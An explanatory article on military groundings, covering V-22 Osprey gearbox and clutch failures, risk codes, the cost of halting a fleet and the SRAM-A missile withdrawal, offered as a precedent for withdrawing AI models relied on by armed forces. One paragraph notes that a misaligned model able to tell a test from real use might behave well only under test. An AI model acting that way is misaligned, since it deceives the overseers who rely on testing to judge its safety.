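# Military groundings as a precedent for withdrawing AI systems that armed forces rely on

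## What a military grounding is and how the decision is made

A military grounding is an order that stops routine use of a whole type of equipment, including examples with nothing visibly wrong, until certain conditions hold. The word comes from aviation, though armed forces have withdrawn other equipment in the same way, including a nuclear missile. American forces grounded the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, after a part failed in a fatal crash, and the F-22 fighter after pilots fell ill with unexplained symptoms. The practice is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces now rely on AI models whose safety nobody can fully establish, and because in 2026 the Pentagon moved to remove one supplier's models from its systems.

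Officers also use the terms "stand-down" and "operational pause". They use them loosely and often choose between them for tone, since "pause" sounds less alarming than "grounded" in a press statement. All three have the same practical effect if routine use stops, though commanders can often still send the equipment out in an emergency.

A restriction is milder than a grounding because the aircraft can still fly, but only within limits such as a maximum altitude or distance from a runway. The airworthiness manual of Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the US Navy's engineering and procurement organisation for aircraft, describes a restriction as a limit on operations "other than full grounding" (NAVAIR, 2016). Engineers who impose one must explain it and state what would allow them to lift it. In December 2024, for instance, NAVAIR (2024) put extra controls on V-22s whose gearboxes had flown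 fewer than a set number of hours, until mechanics upgraded the gearboxes or the hours passed the threshold.

Those last terms are release conditions, meaning what someone has to do or show before normal use resumes. The event or finding that leads directly to a halt is its trigger. A trigger can come long before anyone knows the root cause, which is the underlying reason for the failure. Some fleets have gone back into service with the root cause still unknown.

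### Who can give the order

No US Navy or Marine Corps aircraft may fly without a flight clearance. In this formal document, NAVAIR's engineers give assurance that the aircraft can take off, fly and land safely within stated limits, and confirm that the proper official has accepted the remaining risk. The commander of NAVAIR is the airworthiness authority for both services, and a directorate under the commander signs the clearances. In a briefing on unmanned aircraft, NAVAIR staff say the clearance should also include warnings and cautions that describe the remaining risk to the operator.

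A clearance covers a specific aircraft configuration flown in a specified way. If someone changes the engine controls, the flight software or the weapons under the wings, engineers must check whether the aircraft needs a new clearance. NAVAIR sometimes issues "green box" clearances, which let a developer change software versions without returning for approval each time, but generally only for flight tests of software that cannot affect flight safety.

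Every aircraft needs a clearance, so withdrawing it grounds the fleet. NAVAIR states that a clearance does not itself authorise operation of the aircraft. That decision belongs to the operating command, the organisation whose crews fly the type, and its commander can ground the fleet while every clearance remains valid. A service chief, the senior officer of the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps, can order the same across a whole service. An American fleet can therefore be grounded because engineers have lost confidence in it or because the people who fly it have, and the two decisions do not always come on the same day.

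In Britain, the power to stop military flying rests with named individuals who carry personal legal responsibility, whom the Ministry of Defence (MOD) calls aviation duty holders. Each service chief holds the role automatically and appoints others by name: a two-star officer for each group of aircraft and, below that, usually the commanders of air stations. Under the MOD's *RA 1020*, duty holders should stop routine flying when they identify risks to life that are "not demonstrably" tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, a British legal phrase for the point where the burden of reducing a risk further would far outweigh the benefit. Duty holders answer to the defence secretary through a chain parallel to the ordinary chain of command, and ordinary commanders may not direct them or try to influence them on safety. If budget planners overrule a duty holder's objection, a named senior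 person must take responsibility for that decision in writing, and even then nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the risk.

In war, an operational commander who needs an aircraft to do something outside its approved limits may order it, accepting the risk personally and justifying the order afterwards. The MOD wants such excursions to be as short as possible and treats 72 hours as the reasonable maximum in all but the most exceptional circumstances. After that, either the duty holder should widen the limits or the activity should stop.

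The British counterpart of the flight clearance is the Release to Service. Under the MOD's *RA 1021*, a separate authority issues it on the service chief's behalf, so that the people who will fly the aircraft get an independent check. The authority must first be satisfied that testing has been adequate, that analysts have looked for gaps in the evidence, and that the safety case is mature. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

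### Rating the risk

American engineers describe hazards in a shared notation from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Severity is rated catastrophic (1), critical (2), marginal (3) or negligible (4). Probability is rated frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) or improbable (E), with F for a hazard that designers have eliminated. Warnings and training are never enough to give a hazard an F. Each pairing of a number and a letter is a code with an assigned risk level.

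| Risk level | Codes that fall under it |
|---|---|
| High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B |
| Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B |
| Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Low | 4C, 4D, 4E |

A gearbox flaw that could bring down an aircraft and its crew has a severity of 1, or catastrophic, the category for any hazard that could kill someone or destroy $10 million worth of property. If engineers think the failure is unlikely but possible in the life of any one aircraft, its probability is D. The resulting code, 1D, is a Serious risk, one step below the top level. For a whole fleet, the standard defines D as unlikely, but such that the mishap "can reasonably be expected to occur". An official who accepts a 1D risk across several hundred aircraft is therefore accepting a real possibility of a fatal crash.

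The letters are also coarse. In the sample figures in the standard's appendix, "remote" covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand over an aircraft's life. For a fleet of 400, the code 1D could therefore mean anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.4 expected crashes. A commander can use the code to see which office has to sign, but it is not much help in deciding whether to stop flying this week.

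Before anyone exposes people to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a program manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks, including 1D, must be accepted by the program executive officer, who oversees a portfolio of programs, and High risks by the service's top acquisition official. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users, equal in rank to the person accepting the risk, must also concur. The program executive officer's title and some of the position's powers are changing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the program executive offices, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*. The Air Force made the switch on 4 July 2026, according to its *Transition from Program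 Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

If crashes or user reports show that a risk is higher than engineers thought, someone must accept it again at the revised level. But a risk rating does not by itself ground an aircraft. In *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, counted 28 Serious and Medium risks on the V-22 that remained unresolved in 2025. Their median age was about nine years.

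### When a halt is worth its cost

The matrix covers only one side of the decision. On the other side is the cost of doing without the system: troops who travel by a slower or more dangerous route, crews who lose their skills, a deterrent with a gap in it. The basic rule is to halt when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of the loss if use continues for a given period, L is the size of that loss, and C is the cost of doing without the system for the same period.

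In an example with invented numbers, a transport fleet may have a flaw. Engineers estimate a 2% chance of a crash in each month of flying, and a crash would cost $300 million, counting the aircraft and a money value for the lives lost. The expected loss from flying is 0.02 × $300 million = $6 million a month. Grounding the fleet would cost $10 million a month, so the rule favours flying on. The break-even chance is 10/300, or about 3.3% a month. If a second aircraft came back damaged and the engineers raised their estimate to 5%, the expected loss would be $15 million a month and the rule would favour grounding the fleet.

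Real halts are mostly investigations, but that calculation treats a halt only as a way to avoid risk. Suppose the 2% monthly crash risk is an average. There is a 40% chance that the whole fleet has the flaw, which makes the monthly risk 5%, and a 60% chance that there is no flaw. Flying on for a year has an expected cost of 12 × $6 million = $72 million, and grounding the fleet for the year costs $120 million. A one-month halt in which nobody learns anything costs $10 million plus eleven months of the old risk, or $76 million, which is worse than never stopping. If engineers instead use that month to open every gearbox and find out whether the flaw exists, and the fleet stays grounded for a second month of repairs only if it does, the expected cost falls to $10 million + 0.4 × $10 million = $14 million. Halting is then much the better choice, even though grounding still costs more per month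 than flying.

This only works if the engineers need the halt in order to learn. If they could find the answer by dismantling a few gearboxes while the rest of the fleet flew, the month would cost $6 million in risk instead of $10 million in lost use, and the total would be $10 million. An argument for halting "until we know more" therefore depends on what the halt would make it possible to find out.

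A substitute lowers C, the cost of doing without the fleet. If other aircraft can take over most of the work, so that C is $3 million a month, the plain rule favors grounding, because continuing to fly costs $6 million a month. Grounding the fleet for inspection and possible repair also costs less than flying through the inspection month, at $4.2 million against $7.2 million. However, C should include the substitute's own dangers, which are easy to forget, such as the risk to soldiers who may travel by road when their helicopters are grounded.

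Commanders do not usually write out calculations like these, and there is no agreed way to weigh lives against readiness. The rule still helps identify the source of a disagreement. Two officers who differ over a grounding may agree on the chance of a crash but disagree on how valuable the fleet is that month, or the reverse, and different evidence would settle each disagreement.

### Danger and doubt

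The least reliable term in the formula is often p. Sometimes there is evidence of danger, meaning signs that a system is harming or will harm people, such as a crash, a cracked part or a cluster of illnesses. Engineers may disagree about how much a crack raises the odds, but they can use it to estimate p. In other cases there is only a lack of assurance, meaning there are no good grounds for believing the system safe but no sign yet that it is dangerous. Then p could be tiny or large, and nobody has the data to tell which. Anyone who still uses the formula has to guess p, and that guess will determine the result.

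Institutions decide in advance who has to prove what when an aircraft's safety is uncertain. Under the British wording, "not demonstrably" tolerable, once a duty holder has identified a risk to life, a failure to show that it is tolerable is, on paper, enough reason to stop. The American naval rule allows flight despite some doubts in certain settings. If an aircraft meets the basic safety-of-flight requirements but the data leave questions about its airworthiness, NAVAIR will issue the clearance once engineers have documented and reduced the risks, and whether to fly becomes an operational decision. NAVAIR mostly keeps this route for test flying and certain unmanned or contractor-operated aircraft, so it would be wrong to read it as policy for a troop transport.

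The timing of the decision also matters. The entry threshold is the proof of safety that officials demand before a system enters service, and the halt threshold is the evidence they need to stop one already in use. The two are close on paper, because the same matrix and acceptance rules apply to both, but the halt threshold is usually harder to reach in practice. The decision rule explains much of this gap, even when everyone acts in good faith. Before a system enters service, going without it means carrying on as before, so C is small. Some years later, the old equipment has gone, the crews have retrained and war plans assume the new machine. C has grown, and doubts that would once have kept the system out of service are no longer enough to ground it. Habit and embarrassment presumably widen the gap.

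For AI models, the most important doubt is about alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Nobody can currently verify alignment by inspection or testing, even for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on which developers spend the most effort. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's output scores well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers can trace some concepts inside the resulting model, but they cannot tell by inspecting it what it will pursue in a situation it has not met. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations that will arise in use. A gearbox does not run better because it is being tested, but a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so a misaligned model might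 pass the same tests as an aligned one.

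## A part that failed in a fatal crash: the V-22 Osprey

American commanders had clear evidence that the V-22 Osprey was dangerous after a gear broke in flight and eight people died. They grounded the whole fleet for three months, one of four times between August 2022 and December 2024 that the armed forces grounded some or all of their Ospreys. The program's engineers had already been studying the risk of such a gearbox failure for years, but their studies had not led to a grounding.

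In June 2025 the Marine Corps had 348 Ospreys, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29, according to GAO. The Osprey has an engine and a large rotor at each wingtip. They point upwards for take-off and tilt forwards for fast flight. An Osprey with lift on only one side rolls over, so the designers joined the two sides with a shaft through the wing. If one engine fails, the other can turn both rotors.

### Slipping clutches

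Each engine drives its rotor's gearbox through an assembly called the input quill, which contains a clutch. The clutch sometimes slips, and a shaft through the wing then supplies power from the other engine, as designed. But when the clutch catches again, the torque jumps and the aircraft lurches. Crews call this a hard clutch engagement, and a bad one can make the Osprey difficult to control.

On 16 August 2022, Lt. Gen. Jim Slife, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, grounded all 52 of the command's Ospreys indefinitely (Breaking Defense, 2022). The command had recorded four hard clutch engagements since 2017, none of which had injured anyone. Two had occurred in the previous six weeks, according to Air Force Magazine.

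Judging by that timing, something had probably changed, though the command did not know what. At the old rate of two incidents in five years, the chance of two or more in any given six weeks is about one in a thousand. The chance of such a pair occurring at any point in five years is still under one in ten.

The Marine Corps did not join the stand-down. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the two services disagreed about whether crews could safely fly the aircraft. Both positions may have been reasonable. According to GAO figures, the Air Force's Ospreys averaged about 51 serious accidents from all causes per 100,000 flight hours between fiscal years 2015 and 2022, against about 9 for the Marines'. The Air Force also had far fewer Ospreys to ground. With a higher chance of a crash and less to lose by stopping, it could have had good reason to halt flights over a clutch problem that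 did not justify a halt in the Marine Corps. NAVAIR officials later listed the services' differing risk tolerance among the reasons safety fixes took so long, according to Defense One (2025).

Task & Purpose's *V-22 Ospreys grounded over hard clutch issue* reports that the Air Force's Ospreys went back to flying with work-arounds. The next halt came on the recommendation of the program office that manages the aircraft for all three services. NAVAIR announced that the services had put a time limit on the input quill from 3 February 2023, and Janes gives the limit as 800 flight hours. An Osprey whose quill had flown longer stayed on the ground until mechanics replaced the part, while the rest of the fleet kept flying. This was a restriction on the fleet rather than a grounding, though a squadron with old quills would have noticed little difference.

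Crews first reported the clutch fault in 2010, and engineers rated it 1D, a Serious risk. The program redesigned the clutch, ran tests and updated its guidance and simulators, but its engineers did not fully understand how the quill was failing. NAVAIR's reviewers concluded in 2025 that the program had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023, according to the trade publication The Air Current (2025). The year before that, in June 2022, the fault caused a fatal Marine Corps crash. Limiting how long a quill could stay in service required no new design, only a good reason to believe that age mattered, but the limit came 13 years after the first report.

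### The crash off Yakushima

In September 2023, after three fatal crashes in 18 months, NAVAIR ordered a comprehensive review of the Osprey. On 29 November, an Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard.

The crew had left the Marine base at Iwakuni for Okinawa as part of an exercise. Each of the Osprey's rotor gearboxes contains three magnetic detectors that catch flakes of metal in the oil. When a detector catches a flake, it passes a current through it to burn it away. If that works, the crew sees an advisory, a line of white text with no sound. If three attempts in a row fail, the crew gets a caution, in yellow and with a tone. The recovered flight data, published in the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, give this sequence for the left gearbox:

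| Local time | Event | Time before the gearbox failed |
|---|---|---|
| 13:09 | Take-off from Iwakuni | 90 minutes |
| 13:50 | First advisory, with another 23 seconds later | 49 minutes |
| 14:03 | Third advisory: crew should land "as soon as practical" | 36 minutes |
| 14:09 | Fourth advisory | 31 minutes |
| 14:18 | Fifth advisory | 21 minutes |
| 14:21 | Caution: crew should land "as soon as possible" | 18 minutes |
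| 14:36 | Chip detector fails | 3 minutes |
| 14:39 | Gearbox fails | 0 |

When the third advisory appeared, the aircraft was about ten miles from a suitable airfield. The instruction to land "as soon as practical" leaves the place and time to the pilot, and he chose to continue across almost 300 nautical miles of open water. After the caution he turned for Yakushima airport, 60 miles away, although there were closer landing sites. Near the airport he told the co-pilot to hold so that a civilian aircraft could take off. The gearbox failed on the final approach, at about 800 feet.

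Inside the gearbox, engine power reaches a large wheel called the bull gear. Teeth at the back of that wheel, called the sun gear, drive five small pinion gears that travel around it inside a fixed ring. The pinions turn another set of gears and then the rotor, which spins about 38 times more slowly than the engine input and with far more torque. Investigators concluded that the failure most likely began with a crack in one of the five pinions and fatigue cracking in the cage around its bearing. The pinion broke up, and at least one piece jammed in the frame that holds the pinions and ground against the sun gear until the sun gear had no teeth left.

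The shaft through the wing could not drive the left rotor either, because it also delivers its power to the bull gear, which comes before the missing teeth on the path to the rotor. With neither engine able to turn the left rotor, the aircraft rolled left, turned over twice and hit the sea. The last recorded speed of the left rotor was 144 revolutions per minute, compared with 416 for the right. Investigators wrote that nothing the crew did after the failure could have saved them.

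The investigators found two causes, the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions, and also criticized the program office. Over several years, the office had assessed the safety of the gearbox and rated the chance of an internal failure as remote or improbable, while accepting that one could destroy the aircraft and kill its crew. It did not always share these findings with the services or make the resulting changes, and nobody changed the training on how to respond to gearbox warnings. The Osprey's vibration monitor detected trouble at the pinion bearing after the first advisory, but crews cannot see its data in flight, and mechanics download it only after landing.

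The pilot's guidance let him continue after the third of the five warnings in the table, and according to the investigators, nobody had told his unit how seriously the program's engineers took the hazard behind that warning. Without this context, the table can make the crew seem to have ignored all five warnings.

### Three months on the ground

Air Force Special Operations Command stopped flying its Ospreys first. On 6 December 2023, a week after the crash, NAVAIR grounded every variant. Officials said they did so because of early signs of a material failure, and that the underlying cause of the failure was "unknown at this time", according to the announcement reproduced in the U.S. Marine Corps' *V-22 Osprey Grounding* (2023). During the investigation, Air Force Special Operations Command reported in its *CV-22 Mishap Investigation Update* that the Air Force knew what had failed but not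 why.

NAVAIR lifted the grounding at 7 a.m. on 8 March 2024, after 93 days. According to the U.S. Navy's *NAVAIR returns V-22 Osprey to flight status* (2024), maintenance and procedural changes that addressed the failure allowed flights to resume, and each service then followed its own plan for doing so. The Navy did not list the changes. The best-known restriction requires crews flying over water to stay within 30 minutes of a safe landing spot, and it was still in force after the reviews of December 2025, as The Cipher Brief reported.

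The Yakushima timings give a rough idea of how much protection that limit offers. The gearbox lasted 36 minutes after the third advisory and 18 minutes after the caution. A crew 30 minutes from land that turned back at the third advisory would have landed about six minutes before the gear broke, while one that waited for the caution would still have been over the sea. The limit therefore depends on crews acting on early advisories and on the next gearbox lasting at least as long as this one, and a single crash is not enough evidence that it would.

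The root cause was still unknown when the fleet resumed flying and when the Air Force published its report that August. The commander who led the investigation said that this pinion had never failed before, according to Defense One's *Failed gearbox, crew decisions caused fatal Osprey crash, Air Force says* (2024). Laboratory staff found that the recovered parts met their specifications and had no flaws that predated the crash, but the breakup had destroyed much of the evidence. The Associated Press obtained records that pointed to weak spots in the metal of the gear, according to ABC News' *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash*. The Air Current reported that engineers on the investigation suspected an inclusion, a speck of impurity in the steel where a crack can start, and that NAVAIR had known about the danger of inclusions for more than a decade.

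The release conditions were meant to make another failure less likely to kill anyone, by catching it earlier and keeping crews closer to land, but they did not remove the cause. The Air Force had made a similar decision in 2011, when it returned the F-22 to flight without knowing what had made its pilots ill.

The halt was harder on the Marine Corps than on the Navy. The Navy uses its Ospreys to carry people and urgent cargo to aircraft carriers, and during the halt it relied on its remaining C-2A Greyhounds, the propeller planes that the Osprey was replacing. The Marine Corps had years earlier retired the CH-46, its main troop carrier before the Osprey, which left it with heavy-lift CH-53Es and small utility helicopters for the same work.

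The halt also lowered the Osprey's readiness figures, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the aircraft's other problems. The Air Force reported that just over 30% of its Ospreys were fit for missions in fiscal year 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026). The average for 2020 to 2024 was about 50%. The grounding covered a quarter of the days in fiscal year 2024. Even if every aircraft counted as unavailable on those days, a fleet with a normal rate of 50% would have averaged about 37%, so the grounding alone does not explain the low figure.

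### Another gear, eight months later

On 20 November 2024, a gear failed in the left gearbox of another Air Force Osprey near Melrose Air Force Range in New Mexico. The crew landed safely, and the damage came to about $2.8 million. This time the broken part survived well enough for investigators to reach a firm finding. They blamed an inclusion in the gear and said the gear's poor design had substantially contributed, according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases CV-22B Accident Investigation Board report* (2026).

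The March release conditions had passed a test in one sense, since a gear broke and nobody died. But it was an easy test, because the gear was on the input side of the gearbox and was not the part that had failed in the fatal crash, and the crew was flying over New Mexico rather than the open sea.

The Air Current calls the halt that followed a partial grounding. On 20 December NAVAIR ordered mechanics to check the flight hours on every gearbox before the aircraft's next flight. Aircraft at or above a set number of hours went back to the March 2024 controls, while those below it got the extra controls described earlier. NAVAIR kept the threshold, the number of aircraft affected and the controls secret, citing operational security.

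The rule treats newer gearboxes as riskier, whereas the 2023 clutch limit had grounded aircraft with old quills. Engineers had reviewed past inclusion failures and found that most came early in a gear's life, so hours flown without trouble are evidence that a gear has no bad inclusion.

An invented example shows how strong that evidence can be. Suppose one gear in 100 has a dangerous inclusion, and 80% of those gears fail before the threshold. Of every 100 gears, 99 sound ones and an average of 0.2 bad ones get past it. The chance that a surviving gear is bad is 0.2 / 99.2, or about 0.2%, a fifth of what it was when the gear was new. The older aircraft are therefore safer to fly, even though nobody has inspected or repaired them.

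NAVAIR also decided to make the critical gears from cleaner steel, melted three times instead of twice. An internal assessment from December 2024, obtained by The Air Current, estimated that the new steel would cut inclusion failures by 85%. It concluded that even this would not bring catastrophic failures below one per million flight hours, and that the risk would stay at 1D "for the foreseeable future". If the new steel would cut catastrophic failures by the same proportion, the engineers must have put the existing rate above one per 150,000 hours. That is higher than the rate in the fleet's record, but it was their working estimate while most of the fleet was flying.

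### What the reviews found

GAO and NAVAIR both published reviews of the Osprey on 12 December 2025. Press accounts have muddled the numbers, mostly by confusing the severity of an accident with the overall level of a risk. Of the 28 Serious and Medium risks that GAO counted as unresolved, 17 had been open for between six and 14 years. That count excludes six hazards common to all military flying, such as bird strikes, which the program office expects to keep listing for as long as the Osprey flies.

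A risk rated Medium can still be catastrophic. The Air Current counted 28 potentially catastrophic risks in NAVAIR's review, 12 coded 1D and 16 coded 1E, and the 1E risks rate only as Medium. No other Navy aircraft has as many open 1D risks. The F-35 has more unresolved catastrophic risks in total, but only two of them are 1D. The Osprey's unresolved catastrophic risks have been open for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft, the Associated Press reported in Newsday.

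NAVAIR's reviewers found that six of the twelve 1D risks had already occurred, in 74 in-flight events over the life of the program, three of them catastrophic. The review summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* also counted 22 cracked gears since 2006. The pinion that broke in the crash off Yakushima may have been the first of its kind to fail, but other gears had broken before.

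GAO found that the program office had closed 45 of the 79 system risk assessments made since 2010. It counted 19 as still open, meaning that staff had identified a risk but had not yet analysed or responded to it, and staff were monitoring the other 15 for trends. Officials blamed difficult engineering problems, shifting funding, and the difficulty of taking aircraft away from three services at once to modify them. The services had also held no joint conference on Osprey emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025.

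Human error was a more common cause of serious accidents than faulty parts. Of the 242 reported causes GAO counted, 138 were human errors and 73 were material failures. The main worries of the units GAO visited included pilots rushed through training and tired maintenance crews, but the program office considered these outside its responsibility because each service manages its own people. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the Marine Corps averaged 13.9 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 62% more than in the previous eight years, and the Air Force averaged 88.7, 75% more.

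The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) lists 29 catastrophic risks eliminated since 2006 and 176 completed hardware safety changes. If those numbers are right, the open risks are partly those left after the easier ones were fixed, so their age makes the office look slower than it is. That does not explain why a known clutch fault went so long without a time limit.

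NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under its existing controls and accepted 32 recommendations from its reviewers. GAO made five recommendations of its own, and the Department of Defense agreed with all of them. GAO still listed all five as open in July 2026.

### Repairs into the 2030s

The first gearboxes with the cleaner steel went into aircraft in January 2026, about half a year later than the program office had planned. Deliveries run at 12 a month. In February, Brig. Gen. David Walsh told Congress on the program's behalf that every Osprey would have the new gearboxes by 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But NAVAIR's review gives 2033 as the completion date, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025), and Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* gives January 2033 for the Marine Corps fleet.

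The later date fits the production rate much better. The three services have about 430 Ospreys with two of these gearboxes each, or about 860 gearboxes. At 12 a month, that many would take six years, until the start of 2032, without any delays. Walsh may have meant something narrower, such as the start of full-rate work, but the whole fleet could not be finished by 2027 at the rate he and his colleagues gave Congress.

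Engineers have also redesigned the input quill. The first aircraft should get the new part in late 2027 and the last by 2034. Crews first reported the clutch fault in 2010, so the full repair will have taken about 24 years.

In the meantime, the services are adding kits that monitor vibration in the gearbox. An order for 73 of them in 2026 cost $35.5 million, or just under $500,000 each, according to Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation*. Of all the changes, this one most directly addresses the problem on the Yakushima flight, where an instrument recorded the failing bearing but the crew could not see the data. Officials said in late 2025 that the fleet would not return to unrestricted flying until 2026, a year later than planned.

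### Why one crash stopped the fleet

Part of the answer is that the risk in any one month was small. ExecutiveGov's *Marine Corps Completes MV-22B Osprey Program of Record* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps alone had flown its Ospreys for more than 686,500 hours by July 2026. Three catastrophic outcomes from known 1D risks across all the services therefore amount to at most about 4.4 per million flight hours. Marine Ospreys have averaged roughly 3,000 hours a month since 2007, so their chance of such an accident in any one month is up to 1.3%, below the 3.3% break-even point in the invented example of the transport fleet. An officer who decided month by month could correctly follow the rule and keep flying every time, while the chance of at least one such accident over ten years climbed to about 80%.

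That does not excuse the delay in fixing things. When a risk is steady and well understood, engineers learn little from a halt, so the sensible response is to repair the fault quickly while flying continues. NAVAIR's reviewers found that the program often identified risks without working to close them. Not halting the fleet over the gears before 2023 was defensible, but leaving the gears as they were for a decade is much harder to defend.

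The matrix made the problem harder to see, because engineers rate each hazard by itself. Twelve separate risks at 1D, each just above one catastrophe per million hours, add up to at least 12 per million, but the matrix had no box for the total. NAVAIR's review criticised the lack of any standard for cumulative risk, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle. The program office had the gearbox assessments, but its findings did not reliably reach the operating commands, which had the power to order a stand-down.

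A pinion failure had been a remote event on paper until the crash off Yakushima. After the crash, engineers knew that a pinion could fail but not why, so they could not tell a good aircraft from a bad one. They could sort quills by age in February 2023 and gearboxes by flight hours in December 2024, and both times part of the fleet kept flying or soon returned. In December 2023 they had no way to sort the aircraft, so every Osprey was equally suspect, and a halt gave them time to learn more.

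Deaths alone do not explain the groundings. The Air Force grounded its whole Osprey fleet in August 2022 because of four incidents that had hurt nobody in its aircraft. Four fatal Osprey crashes killed 20 people between 2022 and 2023, and only the last led to a grounding of every variant. The August 2022 and December 2023 groundings both followed a sudden change that nobody could explain. In 2022 the rate of clutch failures jumped, and in 2023 a pinion broke for the first time. When a hazard has a risk code and a signed acceptance and stays at the same level for ten years, nothing prompts commanders to act on any particular day.

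Acting also becomes harder the longer an aircraft is in service. The Air Current notes that a 1D risk is far more frequent than certifiers accept for almost any new aircraft, and NAVAIR's reviewers found that the command does not regularly check whether aircraft in service still meet the original standards. With its present open risks, the Osprey might well have failed the threshold for entering service in 2007. Today it provides 75% of the Marine Corps' helicopter-type troop transport. The corps took delivery of its last one, the 359th, on 28 July 2026, and plans to fly the type until at least 2055. Lt. Gen. William Swan, who runs Marine aviation, said that commanders now plan operations assuming the aircraft will be available.

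## Risk calculated on paper: the SRAM-A missile and the Nimrod aircraft

The Osprey's engineers calculated the risk of a gearbox failure for years, but no commander grounded the fleet based on their figures. Analysis has led to a withdrawal at least once, though. In June 1990 the US defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took a nuclear missile called the SRAM-A off the bombers kept ready for war, because scientists feared that its warhead could scatter plutonium in a fire. No SRAM-A had ever done so. By contrast, British engineers and officials rated a fire hazard on the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, as tolerable, and in 2006 a fire from that source killed all 14 people aboard one of the aircraft.

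### How a fire could scatter plutonium

Bomber crews would have fired the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM) at Soviet air defences on the way to their targets. The Air Force had 1,500 built between 1971 and 1975, each with an estimated yield of 170,000 tons of TNT, according to Stars and Stripes' *Bombers' missiles ordered removed* (1990). Some of the bombers that carried it stood ground alert, fuelled, loaded and ready to fly within minutes. They did not fly training missions with the missile aboard.

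The danger was therefore on the ground. That summer, Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review the safety of nuclear weapons. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), described two ways an accident could start. A bomber could catch fire while its crew practised starting the engines, or another aircraft using the runway could crash into it.

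The missile's warhead, the W69, surrounded its plutonium with ordinary high explosive, which in war would crush the plutonium and start the nuclear explosion. In a fierce fire or a crash this explosive would probably detonate by itself, and the blast would break the plutonium into particles fine enough to lodge in people's lungs. The panel estimated that one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, which would cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up. If the explosive only burned, the contaminated area would be about one square kilometre.

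Weapon designers already had a remedy in insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979. It detonates on impact only above about 1,200 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for the older kind. But it holds a third less energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier or less powerful. At the start of 1990, only a quarter of American nuclear weapons had it.

A nuclear explosion was much less likely than an accident that scattered plutonium, but the panel did not rule it out. Under rules dating from 1968, the chance that an accident would set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a million. Newer warheads meet the rule with two switches that block the firing circuit. Tests gave engineers confidence that stray energy in an accident would get past each switch less than once in a thousand times, so if the switches fail independently, the chance of it passing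 both is below one in a million. The W69 had no such system, and the panel named the SRAM-A as a weapon that failed the 1968 criteria. The government had set no numerical limit for scattered plutonium.

### The fire at Grand Forks

Part of the feared chain of events had already happened. In September 1980 a B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. Strong winds fanned the flames for several hours while firefighters hosed the bomb bay, where the paint was bubbling. According to Prairie Public's *January 27* (2023), callers to Boeing and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, found nobody who knew what to do.

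Prairie Public reports that the aircraft carried eight nuclear missiles and four hydrogen bombs. The Air Force has not officially confirmed that the aircraft was carrying SRAMs, though The National Interest's *41 Years Ago, a B-52 Bomber Nearly Rained Radiation on America* calls it probable. If it carried eight SRAMs and all of them had detonated, the Drell panel's figure implies that they would have contaminated roughly 800 square kilometres, or about 300 square miles. Roger Batzel, then director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators in a closed session in 1988 that the result could have been "probably worse than Chernobyl", according to The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe*.

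The SRAM-A case therefore combined a real accident with analysis. The fire reached a loaded bomber, but the next steps, in which heat would reach the warheads and detonate their explosive, existed only in calculations and in laboratory measurements of how the explosive behaves. Those measurements were good, so anyone who accepted that an alert bomber could burn, which was hard to deny after 1980, had to assume little more to conclude that the explosive could detonate.

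### Sixteen years of warnings

People had been raising concerns about the deployed missile since 1974, according to the Drell panel. A presidential task group under William Clark reported in 1985 that engineers had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, but that nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984. In 1988 an Energy Department review under Gordon Moe warned that attention to safety had waned. The following year the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved new handling procedures for the SRAM-A, which stayed on alert.

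On 23 May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told a Senate committee that the SRAM-A should come off the bombers on alert. Their testimony was impromptu and seemed to surprise both departments responsible for the weapon, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Roanoke Times (1990). The directors had been worried for more than a year, and President Bush had been briefed on the problem in January. The Air Force replied that the missile was "a safe weapon system". John Tuck, an undersecretary of energy, expected it to come off alert but wanted to wait for a safety study due the next month.

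On 8 June, 16 days after the hearing, Cheney ordered the Air Force to take the missile off alert bombers until the safety studies were complete. In the same statement, he maintained that the missile posed no safety hazard. He had consulted the directors and received further information, which he did not describe.

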